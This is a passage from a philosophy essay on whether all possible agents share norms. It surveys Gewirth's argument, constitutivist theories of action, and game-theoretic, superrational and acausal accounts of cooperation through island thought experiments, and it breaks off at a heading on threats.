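Suppose Anna doesn't mind whether she lives or dies. In Beyleveld's version of the argument, her indifference isn't a fault, because she controls her own right and can tell Ben to take the water. But she must still respect Ben's right to his own, so she would have to protect in his case something she would happily give up in hers. Her actual concerns cannot explain why. Beyleveld relies instead on the conditional claim that she ought to defend her agency if she wishes to go on being an agent, which he thinks she must accept even if she has no such wish. For an agent like Anna, the argument depends almost entirely on the disputed step from a claim about oneself to a duty towards others.

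A being that nobody could harm or help would have no practical use for the claim that others ought not to interfere with it. Beyleveld says that all agents must be vulnerable, meaning that something could thwart their ends and that they need means to achieve them. A being without any vulnerability would therefore not be an agent in his sense, even though it might act for purposes. This protects the argument by limiting whom it covers. The argument would still cover a being that could be harmed in principle but was far too powerful for Ben to harm. That being could say that others ought not to interfere if they ever became able to, though its own needs would give it little reason to care.

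In Gewirth's theory, greater ability would not bring greater rights. When Arval Morris accused the theory of elitism, Gewirth replied that the rights depend on being an agent with purposes one wants to fulfil, and that all beings who meet his definition are equally such agents. A brilliant planner would therefore have no stronger claim to its freedom than Anna has to hers.

Suppose a robot washes up on the island and behaves just like an agent. Anna cannot be certain that it is one, but according to Beyleveld she cannot be certain about Ben either. He argues that she should treat both as agents, because treating an agent as a mere thing would violate its rights, while the opposite mistake would violate nobody's rights.

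This is sensible when caution does little harm, but it can do a lot. Suppose the robot and Ben's pacemaker both need the only battery. If the robot is not an agent, giving it an equal chance of getting the battery could mean that Ben dies for the sake of something with no purposes. Anna would need to know how likely the robot was to be an agent, and she might not be able to tell from its behaviour. The robot's own duties to Anna and Ben also depend on whether it really is an agent, not on whether it seems like one.

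### A requirement that need not appeal

Even if every stage succeeded, Anna might not find it appealing to leave Ben's water alone. She would be committed to doing so, as someone who accepts the premises of a valid proof is committed to its conclusion, but she could still want the water and take it. Millard Shumaker objected that the "pain" of self-contradiction might not deter an agent from violating the principle. Beyleveld does not claim that it would, and he points out that if understanding the principle guaranteed obedience, no agent could ever act irrationally. A further question is whether an agent could escape the principle by asking why it should be an agent at all.

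The principle also doesn't give everyone the same outcome to aim at. It requires Anna and Ben each to respect other agents' rights, and on the island both can succeed. But the raft has room for only one of them. Gewirth requires agents to help others only when they can do so without a comparable loss to themselves, so neither castaway would have to give up the place for the other. Both could accept the principle and still hope for different outcomes.

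The wrecker can also break the principle without being inconsistent by the standards of decision theory, since he can satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms while trying to drown everyone. Gewirth would say that the wrecker is inconsistent in another way, because he must claim for himself a right that he denies to the castaways. Gewirth would say the same of Caligula, whom Street considers perfectly coherent. If Gewirth is right, Caligula is making a mistake in reasoning when he tortures people, but he may still enjoy torturing them just as much.

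## Aims said to be built into all action

Gewirth began with what an agent needs. A more direct approach is to look for an aim that every agent has just because it is acting. If there were such an aim, the wrecker and Caligula would have it whenever they did anything, so nobody would need to persuade them to adopt it. Constitutivists, who base norms on what it is to act or to be an agent, have proposed several such aims.

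### The example of chess

Katsafanas (2018), in *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons*, explains the idea with chess. Someone who moves the pieces by the rules but makes no effort towards checkmate is not playing chess. All chess players therefore share an aim, and this is no coincidence, because having the aim is part of what makes them chess players. Katsafanas calls a goal the constitutive aim of an activity if two conditions hold:

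1. Every instance of the activity aims at the goal.
2. Aiming at the goal is part of what makes something an instance of the activity.

Chess players usually have aims besides checkmate. A player who could force checkmate in two moves may delay it to try a new strategy, and a parent may try to lose to a child. Katsafanas would say that the parent is playing a more complicated variant of chess, in which another aim takes priority over checkmate. That is harmless for chess, but a constitutivist who set aside every awkward case as a variant of action would no longer be talking about all agents.

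Katsafanas gets from aims to reasons with a principle he calls Success, which holds that an activity's aim is a standard of success for that activity and gives reasons for action. If moving a rook would bring checkmate closer, a chess player has a reason to move it. People can escape such reasons by giving up chess. But they can't choose to give up acting, because whatever results from a choice is an action, as Garnett explains in a review of Christine Korsgaard's book *Self-Constitution* (2009). If action itself had a constitutive aim, that aim would give every agent reasons.

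A constitutive aim would solve an old problem about reasons. Suppose Allen wants to murder his uncle for revenge and an inheritance. He has no qualms about it and is sure he won't be caught. If reasons depend on the desires people happen to have, Allen seems to have no reason not to do it. But if reasons don't depend on desires, it is hard to see how they could motivate him. Allen could not lack a constitutive aim, so it could give him both a reason and a motive.

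Some philosophers reject Success because it implies that a terrorist has a reason to plant a bomb. They may prefer to say that reason requires people either to take the means to their aims or to give the aims up, so the terrorist could meet the requirement by giving up his aim. Katsafanas thinks constitutivists can accept this, because nobody can give up a constitutive aim and still act.

The harder problem is to find an aim that all actions share. If driving meant operating a vehicle while trying to obey the traffic laws, every driver would have a reason to stop at red lights. But people can drive without caring about the law. Similarly, a definition of action that includes a substantial aim makes it easy to derive reasons, but it excludes agents who lack that aim. A minimal definition includes every agent but may yield very few reasons.

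On the most minimal definition, to act is to try to bring something about. Katsafanas, in *Constitutivism*, argues that anyone who tries to bring about an end must also try to take some of the means to it, so taking the means to one's ends is the best candidate for a constitutive aim, one built into all action. But a wrecker boring holes in a lifeboat does this as much as a rescuer launching one. The theories of Korsgaard, Velleman, Katsafanas and Smith all try to derive more than this from the nature of action.

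### Korsgaard on unity

Korsgaard starts from the difference between what people do and what merely happens in them. A twitch comes from some part of a person, while an action comes from the person as a whole. Katsafanas outlines her argument roughly as follows:

1. A movement is an action only if it comes from the agent as a unified whole.
2. Self-conscious agents can step back from their desires, so they need a principle for choosing between them.
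3. They act as a unified whole only if the principle they choose by unifies them.
4. Only the categorical imperative fully unifies an agent.
5. The categorical imperative is therefore the constitutive principle of action.

Suppose Anna wants both to go for a walk and to keep working. She could follow the principle "I'll act on whichever desire is strongest" or the principle "I'll do the honourable thing." Korsgaard thinks that different principles unify Anna to different degrees. Her earlier article, *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant* (1999), describes good action as unifying a person into a "constitutional system". On this view, deliberation lets the whole person decide, as a constitution lets a whole country decide, instead of leaving the decision to whichever part is strongest.

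The categorical imperative is the rule that people should act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. It would rule out lying and exploiting others, and Korsgaard believes that "Enlightenment morality" follows from it. This theory is the most ambitious of the four, since it would give every self-conscious agent something close to the morality many people already accept. The theory doesn't need Success, because the categorical imperative is already a norm.

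But a wicked agent can apparently be unified too. Suppose Caligula lives by the principle of causing as much suffering as he can. He gives up sleep, comfort and friendship for it, never wavers and has no regrets. He seems more unified than most decent people, who are often torn between kindness and convenience. *Defective Actions and Tyrannical Souls* accordingly argues that Korsgaard cannot adequately explain how evil actions and evil people are possible.

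Korsgaard replies that unity comes in degrees. A good action unifies its agent fully. A bad one does so only partly, but it still counts as an action, just as someone who blunders away a queen is still playing chess. This explains how bad actions are possible, but not what Caligula lacks. If he counts as divided only because he could not will everyone to follow his principle, then "unified" already means something like "moral". Katsafanas adds that if a little unity is enough for acting, it isn't clear why an agent must aim for complete unity.

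Garnett's review, *Practical reason and the unity of agency*, also questions the second step, where Korsgaard argues that someone who decided each case as it came, without any general principle, would not really be an agent. If Garnett's doubts are justified, a reflective agent might not need a principle at all, let alone the categorical imperative.

### Valuing anything and valuing humanity

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard had argued from what people value. Her argument, which Baker also discusses, goes roughly like this:

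1. People have reasons to act because they think of themselves in certain ways, for example as a parent or a doctor.
2. Without any such conception of themselves, they would have no reason to act or even to live.
3. In finding this unacceptable, they show that they value their own humanity, meaning their nature as reflective beings who need reasons.
4. Valuing humanity in oneself rationally requires valuing it in others.

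Since "humanity" here means a reflective nature, the conclusion would extend to a reflective alien. It would favour respecting and helping all such beings.

Street, who defended the ideally coherent eccentrics, agrees that people cannot value something while believing there is no reason at all to value it. But she thinks one value can justify another without a more basic value that justifies both. Ben might value carving because it teaches patience, patience because it makes him a better friend, and friendship partly because he enjoys carving with his friends. He can give a reason for each without mentioning humanity.

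A Kantian could object that this leaves the whole set of values without support. Street accepts that nothing outside the set justifies it. People can criticise one value only by relying on others, so they can try to make their values consistent but cannot assess all of them at once. If she is right, valuing something commits an agent only to having a coherent set of values, which Caligula could have.

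The last step also faces the problem of the raft. Anna may value her own reflective nature without valuing Ben's. Korsgaard knew this, and wrote that if reasons were private, "consistency would not force me to take your reasons into account". She holds that reasons are public, so Anna's reasons can also be reasons for Ben. But that claim is most of what she needs to prove. *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard's approach to ethics* concludes that neither her argument from valuing nor another linking the categorical imperative to autonomy can support the moral theory she bases on them.

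### Velleman on making sense of oneself

People usually know what they are doing without having to watch themselves do it. Someone walking to the office doesn't need to study their feet to find out where they are going. The philosopher David Velleman builds his theory on this fact. In Katsafanas's outline, the steps are:

1. Anyone who does something intentionally knows immediately that they are doing it.
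2. The best explanation is that agents want to know what they are doing, and satisfy this desire by forming expectations about what they will do and then fulfilling them.
3. This desire is among the causes of every action, and is part of what makes it an action.
4. Every action therefore aims at self-understanding.
5. By Success, agents have a reason to do what they will understand themselves to be doing.

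Suppose Clara wants a cup of coffee. If she walked to the kitchen and poured one, she would know what she was doing, but if she emptied the pot into the sink instead, she would be baffled. Her desire to understand herself inclines her to pour the cup. In general, the theory favours whatever makes sense given an agent's desires, habits and beliefs about itself.

But if Caligula loves watching people suffer and knows that he does, he will easily understand why he is torturing someone. Sudden mercy might puzzle him as much as emptying the coffee pot would puzzle Clara. Self-understanding may therefore give him a reason to go on being cruel.

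Velleman would not regard this as a refutation, because he claims only that the constitutive aim supports norms that "favor morality without requiring or guaranteeing it". People who live together may well make sense of their lives more easily if they are honest and predictable. But an emperor can be predictably cruel, so considerations like these may not move Caligula.

Katsafanas also doubts the argument shows that agents want to understand themselves as well as possible. Many people want to know something about quantum physics and are content with a popular book. Similarly, someone could want to know what they are doing without wanting to know much about themselves. If so, they would have no reason to prefer an action they would understand deeply to one they would understand just well enough.

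It is also uncertain whether agents always know what they are doing. Fix (2026), in *Exceptional Exercises of Constitutive Capacities*, suggests that apparent counterexamples may be exceptional exercises of the capacity to act, which would explain why they seem odd. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that self-knowledge is characteristic of action, but it is less useful for the third step, which requires an aim present in every action.

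Someone who accepted Velleman's steps might still ask why they should want to understand themselves. Velleman replies that the question is a request for self-understanding, so anyone who asks it already has the aim. This makes the aim hard to question but doesn't show that it is important to the person who has it. Caligula, for example, could admit to wanting some insight into himself and still care far more about hurting people.

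### Katsafanas on approval and resistance

Katsafanas's own theory combines two aims. The first concerns the difference between being active and passive in what one does. One person may deliberately snub an acquaintance, while another may avoid the acquaintance because of an anxiety they haven't noticed. Both stay away, but the first person seems more fully in charge.

The second aim comes from the German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche, who explained human behaviour by drives. A drive seeks a kind of activity, and the object it fastens on is only an occasion for that activity. No object satisfies it for good, so it keeps looking for new ones. Katsafanas's argument is roughly this:

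1. People are active in producing an action if they approve of it and would still approve if they knew more about their motives.
2. Whenever people act reflectively, they aim to be active in this sense.
3. Human actions come from drives, which keep seeking new objects and with them new resistance.
4. Every human action therefore also aims at meeting and overcoming resistance.
5. Because this second aim is among the motives of every action, people can fully approve of what they do only if they can approve of seeking resistance.
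6. They therefore have reason to do what gives them resistance to overcome, and to reject values that conflict with this.

Katsafanas says that when he wrote about constitutivism, he aimed both to finish the chapter and to meet and overcome difficulties in writing it. Nietzsche called this second tendency the will to power. It favours climbing a mountain over taking the cable car, and counts against any ideal of life without effort. Katsafanas thinks the two aims he finds in all action can rule out some ethical views and recommend others, but cannot single out one morality as correct.

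The third step describes human motivation, which makes it hard to extend to all agents. A person brushing their teeth doesn't obviously hope for resistance, and a paperclip maximiser could welcome a mountain of paperclips that appeared without any effort. Katsafanas can answer the first example by pointing to evidence that people seek challenges even where they seem to want only results. To the second, he could reply that people still cannot escape an aim that is part of human action. This would be an important result for human ethics, but it concedes that other possible agents may lack the aim.

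All reflective agents might have the first aim, but it doesn't determine what they approve of. A conqueror could fully understand why he invades his neighbours and still be proud of it, and their armies would give him plenty of resistance. If his real motive were an old humiliation he had never admitted to himself, learning this might spoil his approval. But an agent might fully understand other cruel motives and still approve of acting on them.

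### Smith on the ideal agent

The philosopher Michael Smith asks what an ideal agent would want, instead of looking for an aim in every action. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argued that people who kept correcting and unifying their desires would eventually all want the same things. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he admits that this argument failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who start from different moral convictions. Each makes their own beliefs as coherent as possible and finds grounds for rejecting the other's premises, but only Shinger ends up a utilitarian. Smith could not say which of them had reasoned from credible premises without already knowing what is worth desiring, which the argument was supposed to establish.

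His newer argument starts from the idea that some kinds of thing have a built-in standard. A parasite is good as a parasite if it succeeds in living off its host. Similarly, an agent has the capacities to find out what the world is like and to satisfy its desires in it, and is better as an agent the better it does this. An ideal agent would have these capacities to the highest degree, and would have them robustly, meaning that it would not lose them if things were slightly different. Smith (2025), in *The Ethics of Agency*, then argues in the following steps:

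1. An agent is not robust if it depends on its earlier self having happened not to want to deceive or hinder it.
2. An ideal agent must therefore want, for its own sake, to have these capacities in future and not to interfere with its own use of them.
3. An agent is not robust either if it depends on other agents happening not to want to deceive or hinder it.
4. An ideal agent must therefore live among other ideal agents, and all of them must want every agent to have these capacities and want not to interfere with their use.
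5. What ordinary agents have reason to do is what their ideal counterparts would want them to do.
6. Ordinary agents therefore have reason to help other agents have these capacities, and not to interfere with their use.

The desire not to interfere does not protect actions that are themselves interference, so people may still stop Caligula. Otherwise it favours telling the truth, leaving people to pursue their own plans, teaching children and caring for the injured. This is recognisably a morality, with one principle about helping and another about not interfering. The two may conflict, and Smith thinks people must weigh them against each other and against non-moral considerations.

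The desire to help also comes close to giving agents a shared goal. If Anna and Ben were ideal agents, each would want both of them to keep their capacities, so each would value the other's survival for its own sake. They would still have to decide who took the raft, but neither would think only of their own place on it.

The fourth step is the most doubtful. Ben's goodwill towards Anna keeps her safe, but her goodwill towards him does not. Smith can reply that the same standard applies to both, so if Ben needs certain desires to be an ideal agent, Anna needs them too. But an agent with impregnable defences would be safe whatever others wanted. Smith might say that its defences could easily have been weaker. However, he allows an ideal agent to have enough self-control to resist its own apathy and weakness of will, and it is unclear why it could not also have enough power to resist other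 people.

Even if an ideal agent must have these desires, it may not follow that anyone else has reason to act on them. A tapeworm that harms its host effectively is a good parasite, but that gives nobody a reason to help it. Smith would say that agents are different because they can ask what to do, and that their reasons come from the standard for being an agent. Michael Bukowski argues that Smith can show neither that ideal agents have these desires nor that the desires matter for what people ought to do. *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources* defends Smith on both points. David Enoch, in his chapter *Constitutivism*, thinks Smith is still vulnerable to the objection that someone could decline to be an agent.

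Smith does not claim that all actual agents have the desires he describes. He counts kangaroos and great white sharks as agents, although he thinks they lack the concepts needed to have normative reasons. Caligula, a reflective agent, would fall short of the ideal. If the argument works, Caligula has a reason to stop torturing people, but stopping may not appeal to him.

### Agency as mutual recognition

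The theories of Korsgaard and Velleman begin with a single agent and bring in other people later. Samuel (2023), in *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*, thinks that Korsgaard's approach risks getting morality wrong even if it tells people to do the right things. Suppose Ben promises himself to smile at strangers more often, then scowls at one. He has broken his promise, but he hasn't wronged the stranger, because he owed the promise to himself. If all of Ben's duties came from his need to unify himself, his duty not to steal Anna's water might also be owed to himself rather than to her.

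Samuel, drawing on the German philosophers Fichte and Hegel, argues instead that nobody can be an agent alone, because being an agent consists in standing in relations of mutual recognition with others. Recognising someone means treating them as able to judge what matters. If Anna recognises Ben as a judge of what is holy and sees him handle a strange object with reverence, she will be at least slightly inclined to treat it as holy herself. Ben must recognise her in the same way, and both must be aware that they share this relation, as two friends can be aware of watching a sunset together. Korsgaard's agents can step back from their own desires before they have any relations with others, whereas Samuel thinks people learn to do so because others whom they recognise challenge them.

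One could try to derive a morality directly from recognition. Stephen Darwall argues that people who hold one another accountable thereby commit themselves to the equal dignity of free and rational persons. Samuel sympathises, but doubts that a detailed morality follows from such an abstract relation, or from Korsgaard's idea of a unified agent. He compares recognition to the capacity for language, which may develop into English, Spanish or Mandarin. Recognition likewise develops into particular institutions, which settle what people owe each other. For example, someone who wanders into a courtroom and describes what they saw is not a witness, because nobody has recognised them as one.

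Samuel classifies the main positions by whether agency is social and whether duties follow from agency alone:

| | Agency is individual | Agency is social |
|---|---|---|
| Duties follow from agency alone | Korsgaard | Darwall |
| Duties depend on how agency develops | Street | Samuel |

Samuel's own view makes it easier to explain why Ben owes it to Anna not to steal her water, but it favours different actions in different societies. Samuel accepts that a society could consist entirely of roles such as parent and child or subject and ruler, with no general idea of a person. A group of slaveholders might also recognise one another while refusing to recognise their slaves. Samuel can say that people should criticise such practices from within and try to reform them, but admits that those who find their society oppressive may think this too conservative.

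A being that had never met another would not be an agent in Samuel's sense. Samuel points out that even a hermit understands solitude through ideas learned from others. That is plausible for human hermits, but a machine that had always been alone might still plan and make paperclips. One could deny that it was a full agent, but then the theory would not apply to every purposeful mind.

### Flourishing as the aim of every action

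Constitutivism may be older than it looks. Ventham (2025), in *Agency as Normative Kind*, argues that theories based on constitutive aims are really versions of Aristotle's ethics. Aristotle held that people do everything ultimately for the sake of eudaimonia, which translators render as "happiness" or "flourishing". Ventham gives the example of eating porridge. Someone might eat it to have energy for a run, run to stay fit, and stay fit to enjoy various activities in old age. If asked why they want those activities, they will say that the activities make them happy, and it would be strange to ask why they want to be happy. Ventham suggests this short argument:

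1. All agents aim to flourish.
2. The virtues are the excellences that agents need in order to flourish.
3. All agents therefore aim to cultivate virtue.

Katsafanas objected that Aristotelians cannot explain why anyone should care about being a good example of their kind. Ventham replies that people cannot help aiming at being one, which is what constitutivists say about their own aims. This seems a fair reply, because if that answer is good enough for the aims Velleman or Katsafanas proposes, it should also be good enough for the Aristotelian one.

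But the conclusion does not follow from the premises. People can want something without wanting what it requires, because they may not know what that is. Surgeons wanted their patients to recover long before they wanted to sterilise their instruments. Caligula could likewise want to flourish while thinking kindness foolish. At most, the argument shows that if virtue is necessary for his flourishing, he has a reason to become virtuous.

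Flourishing also differs between kinds of beings. Ventham describes it as typical of a species, so an intelligent creature that evolved to live alone might need very different virtues from those a human needs. And each person aims at their own flourishing, as they do with happiness. An Aristotelian can say that a good life includes caring about others, so Anna might flourish even in giving up the raft. But if whatever anyone does counts as an attempt to flourish, the word no longer identifies a particular course of action, which is the same problem as with "satisfaction" and "success".

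### How anyone knows what agency is like

Every theory of this kind depends on an account of agency, and philosophers have mostly based theirs on the kind of agency they know best. Paakkunainen (2026), in *Disability and Nature-First Constitutivism*, argues that common prejudices about disability can distort such accounts. The main example is attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), which affects attention and self-control. A philosopher who assumes that good agents work steadily through their plans might classify someone who works in irregular bursts as defective, without asking whether that person is acting well in a different way.

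Paakkunainen thinks philosophers may be able to avoid such mistakes, but only if they examine their assumptions about disability and look closely at how disabled people act. There may be several forms of agency, each with its own standard of excellence. Constitutivists could accept this and derive different norms for different agents, but they would then have to show that all agents share at least some norms. That would be even harder for nonhuman agents, since nobody has observed most of the possible kinds.

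## Cooperation between agents with different aims

Agents may not need a common aim to follow common rules. People who want different things still keep promises, respect property and trade, because each gets more of what they want that way. If the same were true of all agents, a paperclip maximiser and a saint might both have reason to cooperate.

### A dilemma on the island

Suppose Anna and Ben are still on their island, where Anna wants only a boat and Ben wants only a statue. Ben happens to be a carpenter and Anna a sculptor. A day of Ben's work advances the boat three times as much as a day of Anna's, and a day of Anna's work advances the statue three times as much as a day of Ben's. Each morning they have to choose, without knowing what the other will do, whether to work on their own project or the other's. If a day of work on one's own project counts as 1, the results are as follows,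 with Anna's progress first and Ben's second:

| | Ben works on the boat | Ben works on the statue |
|---|---|---|
| Anna works on the statue | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Anna works on the boat | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Anna gets 1 more by working on her boat, whatever Ben does, and Ben gets 1 more by working on his statue, whatever Anna does. But if both reason like this, each gets 1 when each could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two prisoners who each do better by informing on the other, though both would get shorter sentences if neither informed than if both did.

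### Meeting again

If Anna and Ben face this choice every day, selfishness can cost them something. Suppose each of them helps until the other fails to help, and then never helps again. Let δ, the discount factor, be how much a day's progress tomorrow is worth to them compared with the same progress today. It allows for impatience and for the chance that a ship will take one of them away overnight. If Anna always helps, her total is

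3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

If she works on her boat today, she gets 4 now but only 1 on each later day:

4 + δ + δ² + … = 4 + δ/(1 − δ)

Helping is at least as good for her if δ is 1/3 or more, so even rather impatient people could keep this up.

Cooperation would break down if they knew exactly when the ship was coming. On the last day they would have nothing to lose by being selfish, so neither would help. Helping the day before would then make no difference to the last day, so they wouldn't help the day before either, and so on back to the first day.

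Many other arrangements are stable. If Ben never helps, Anna has no reason to help him, so they could be stuck at 1 each however patient they are. They could also settle into a deal in which Anna helps every day and Ben only every other day, as long as δ is at least about 0.77. Anna would average 1.5 a day and Ben 3.5, but she would accept this because refusing would leave her with 1. According to game theory's folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any feasible division that gives each of them more than 1 a day on average. Repeated play can therefore explain why agents with different aims follow rules, but not why they would all follow the same ones.

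### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

Two strangers who will never meet again can't be motivated to be honest by the prospect of future dealings with each other. David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that honesty can still benefit them. He compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser breaks an agreement whenever that would bring a better result. A constrained maximiser keeps fair agreements with people she expects to keep theirs, even if she could gain by cheating. If people can tell which disposition someone has, they will make deals only with constrained maximisers.

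How well they must be able to tell depends on the payoffs. Suppose many strangers like Anna and Ben arrive on the island and pair off for a single day, and a proportion r of them are constrained maximisers. When two constrained maximisers meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, she wrongly trusts him with probability q, and he exploits her. In all other cases both work for themselves. The average payoffs are then:

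- constrained maximiser: 1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q
- straightforward maximiser: 1 + 3rq

The constrained maximiser does better if

p/q > 1 + 1/(2r)

If half the strangers are constrained maximisers, they must recognise one another more than twice as often as they are fooled by a cheat. If only a tenth are, they must do so more than six times as often.

Gauthier thought people were "translucent", meaning that others can judge their character better than chance but not perfectly. That seems about right for people who know each other, but an alien or a machine might be much harder to judge. Parfit also objected that a useful disposition can lead to irrational actions. Suppose Ben has finished the boat because he correctly believed Anna was trustworthy. Her trustworthiness has already got her what she wanted, and she could now sail away without touching the statue. Gauthier held that if it is rational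 to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it, but Anna could reasonably ask why the second claim follows from the first.

### Superrationality

In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed that cooperation can be rational even if agents meet only once and cannot read each other's character. Suppose Anna and Ben know that they reason in the same way. Any argument that convinces Anna will convince Ben, so either both will help or neither will. Since they get 3 each if both help and 1 each if neither does, Anna should help. Hofstadter called this superrationality and compared it to dividing 507 by 13, where everyone who reasons correctly gets the same answer.

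The two don't have to be exact copies. Caspar Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, works out how closely their decisions must be linked. With the island's payoffs, Anna can expect more from helping if

P(Ben helps, given that Anna helps) − P(Ben helps, given that she doesn't) > 1/3

If Ben is 80% likely to do whatever Anna does, the difference is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. She can then expect 2.4 from helping and 1.6 from working on her boat.

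Causal decision theorists, who judge an action only by its effects, reject this reasoning. Anna's choice doesn't affect Ben's, and whether or not he helps, she gets 1 more by working on her boat. Her helping would be evidence that he is helping too, but it wouldn't cause him to help, just as people carrying umbrellas are evidence of rain but don't cause it. Oesterheld cites a survey of philosophers about Newcomb's problem, which raises the same issue. About 30% took the causal side and about 20% the other, and specialists in decision theory were especially likely to take the causal side.

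The two camps agree about some cases. If Anna knew that someone would copy her tonight and have her play against the copy tomorrow, a causal decision theorist would advise her to commit now to cooperating, because the commitment would cause the copy to cooperate too. But Ben already exists, so nothing Anna commits to will change how he thinks.

Superrational cooperation can also break down when one person learns what the other has decided. Once Anna knows Ben's decision, her own choice gives her no further evidence about it. In experiments that Oesterheld discusses, people in a prisoner's dilemma defected 97% of the time when they knew the other player had defected, and 84% of the time when they knew the other had cooperated. When they didn't know, they defected only 63% of the time. The lower rate is what one would expect if some of them were reasoning superrationally, though the usual explanation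 is that they were reasoning badly. Oesterheld doubts that people have strong superrational intuitions, and thinks ordinary repeated dealings matter much more on Earth.

### Cooperation across a multiverse

Oesterheld is mainly interested in agents too far apart ever to meet. If the universe is vast enough, it probably contains many civilisations, and some of their members probably think about such problems much as people do. One agent might care only about reducing suffering but live in a world with hardly any left, while a distant agent cares only about art and lives in a world full of both art and suffering. Each could do far more for the other's aim than for its own. If they reason alike, each has reason to promote the other's aim, although neither will ever find out what the other did.

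Oesterheld concludes that all such agents should maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions:

compromise utility = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

The argument for a sum comes from a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose each agent maximises expected utility and the compromise does too. If the compromise also ranks one lottery at least as high as another whenever every agent does, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Oesterheld thinks they should be impartial, because an agent that favoured its own values would have to expect similar agents to favour theirs.

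Agents can cooperate without being able to repay those who help them. Anna might help someone who can do nothing for her, because this makes it more likely that agents she cannot help will help her. Pretending to cooperate is pointless, since it would be evidence that distant agents were only pretending too.

### What distant civilisations might agree on

In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), Andrew Critch argues that distant civilisations might do better to work out general norms than to strike separate bargains. His main candidate is respect for boundaries, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence or a national border. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side, so aliens should get humanity's consent before visiting Earth. Critch expects wide agreement on this norm because almost any kind of being needs boundaries to exist and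 function.

The civilisations would have to reach this agreement without talking. They might try to simulate one another, but then each would have to simulate the others simulating it, and so on forever. Critch suggests that they could reason about one another instead, using a result in logic called Payor's lemma. Let x be the claim that all of them keep a certain norm, and let L be the claim "if x is provable, then x is true". Suppose it is provable that they will all keep the norm if L is provable. The rest of the argument is short:

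1. If x is provable, then L is provable too, because L follows from x.
2. If L is provable, then x is true, by the assumption.
3. So if x is provable, x is true. This is L, which the steps so far have proved.
4. Since L is provable, x is true, by the assumption again.

This explains how conditional willingness could be enough for cooperation, but not why a civilisation would be willing. A reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* also doubted that this is the right model, because searching for proofs is impractical and nobody knows how to extend the method far beyond simple games.

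Critch (2026), in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, takes another approach, based on the economist Thomas Schelling's work on coordination. Two people who have to meet in Paris but cannot communicate will probably both go to the Eiffel Tower at noon, because each expects the other to. Now suppose someone asks members of every sort of successful civilisation whether stealing is good or bad, and they all know that everyone is trying to give the most common answer. One simple argument for "bad" is that a civilisation can hardly plan anything without stable expectations about who controls what. The same argument applies to dealings between groups and between civilisations. A simple argument for "good" is much harder to find. Everyone can expect the others to notice this, so Critch concludes that "bad" would be the most common answer and that, by similar reasoning, they would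 call mutually beneficial trade good.

Critch says this is a claim about an answer, not about how anyone behaves. In some communities where Critch grew up, everyone would have known that "bad" was the expected answer to a question about premarital sex, but most people were having it anyway. Likewise, Caligula could enjoy torture just as much while predicting that the rest of the galaxy would condemn it. One reader of *Schelling Goodness* suggested that if the same population were asked whether to follow the common answer or one's own moral sense, the common answer would be one's own moral sense.

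In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) is less specific about what the norms would be. He thinks there is probably a "cosmic host", one or more very powerful beings or civilisations whose preferences and agreements prevail on the largest scale. They might share norms because they had developed similar values, dealt with one another directly, or each taken account of what the others would probably do. Bostrom supposes that a good member of such a community would be cooperative, modest and respectful of the others' interests. *What can we say about the cosmic host* argues that this picture depends on assumptions about how aliens and superintelligent machines would think, and that those assumptions need better support.

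### Agents with nothing to gain

Two agents can make a deal only if some outcome is better for both than having no deal. The rescuer and the wrecker have exactly opposite preferences, so no deal could benefit both. They might each have reason to trade honestly with other people, but that wouldn't settle their conflict over the castaways.

Some agents have no use for particular kinds of cooperation. Oesterheld points out that agents cannot gain from cooperation across a multiverse if they care only about their own mental states or actions, or only about their own part of the universe. A causal decision theorist would also see no reason to take part.

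Most agents that evolved in groups plausibly have something to gain from others. But a possible mind might be alone, or might want something that nobody could help it get.

### Power over the weak

Suppose Anna is strong enough to make Ben work on the boat every day while she works on it too. She then gets 4 a day, and helping him with the statue would reduce this to 3. How patient she is makes no difference, because Ben cannot retaliate.

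Oesterheld replies that the strong can rarely be sure that nobody is stronger. A civilisation that finds a much weaker one could destroy it and take its resources. But if the finder reasons as others do, sparing the weak would be evidence that stronger civilisations will spare it. Oesterheld accepts that a civilisation that knew it was the strongest would not have this reason to spare the weak, unless it had committed itself in advance or followed an "updateless" decision theory. Under such a theory, agents follow the policy they would have chosen before they learned their position.

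Before the shipwreck, Anna might have thought she was equally likely to end up stronger or weaker than Ben. If the stronger always forced the weaker to work, she would get an average of (4 + 0)/2 = 2 a day. If the stronger always cooperated, she would get 3. An updateless Anna would therefore help Ben even after learning that she was the stronger, provided she thought he would have done the same for her. If she were not updateless, she might ask why she should accept 3 a day instead of 4 to guard against a danger she has already escaped.

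A reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* similarly argued that agents with less to fear from others will find the case for being nice less compelling. Norms might even favour the powerful. Bostrom suggests that they could reflect the preferences of a cosmic host, weighted by power or resources, and that humanity should not insist on the weighting it finds fairest.

### Victims who cannot bargain

Babies and animals cannot make agreements, keep them or punish anyone for breaking them. Gauthier accepted that a morality based on mutual benefit leaves out animals and people with severe congenital disabilities. Oesterheld says that superrationality gives agents a reason to help others only if they are also superrational, which leaves out young children, animals and the many philosophers who are causal decision theorists. Like most people, Oesterheld cares about all of them anyway, and takes this as a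 sign that superrationality and morality differ.

Such victims could still get some indirect protection. If enough of the cooperating agents care about animals, a compromise between those agents will take animals into account. But animals would then matter only in the way a painting might, because somebody else happened to care about them. The compromise would allow any amount of cruelty to animals if none of the agents cared about them.

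Humans might be left out too. The reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* suggested that distant civilisations might not consider humans advanced enough to count, or might object to how humans treat animals.

### Threats

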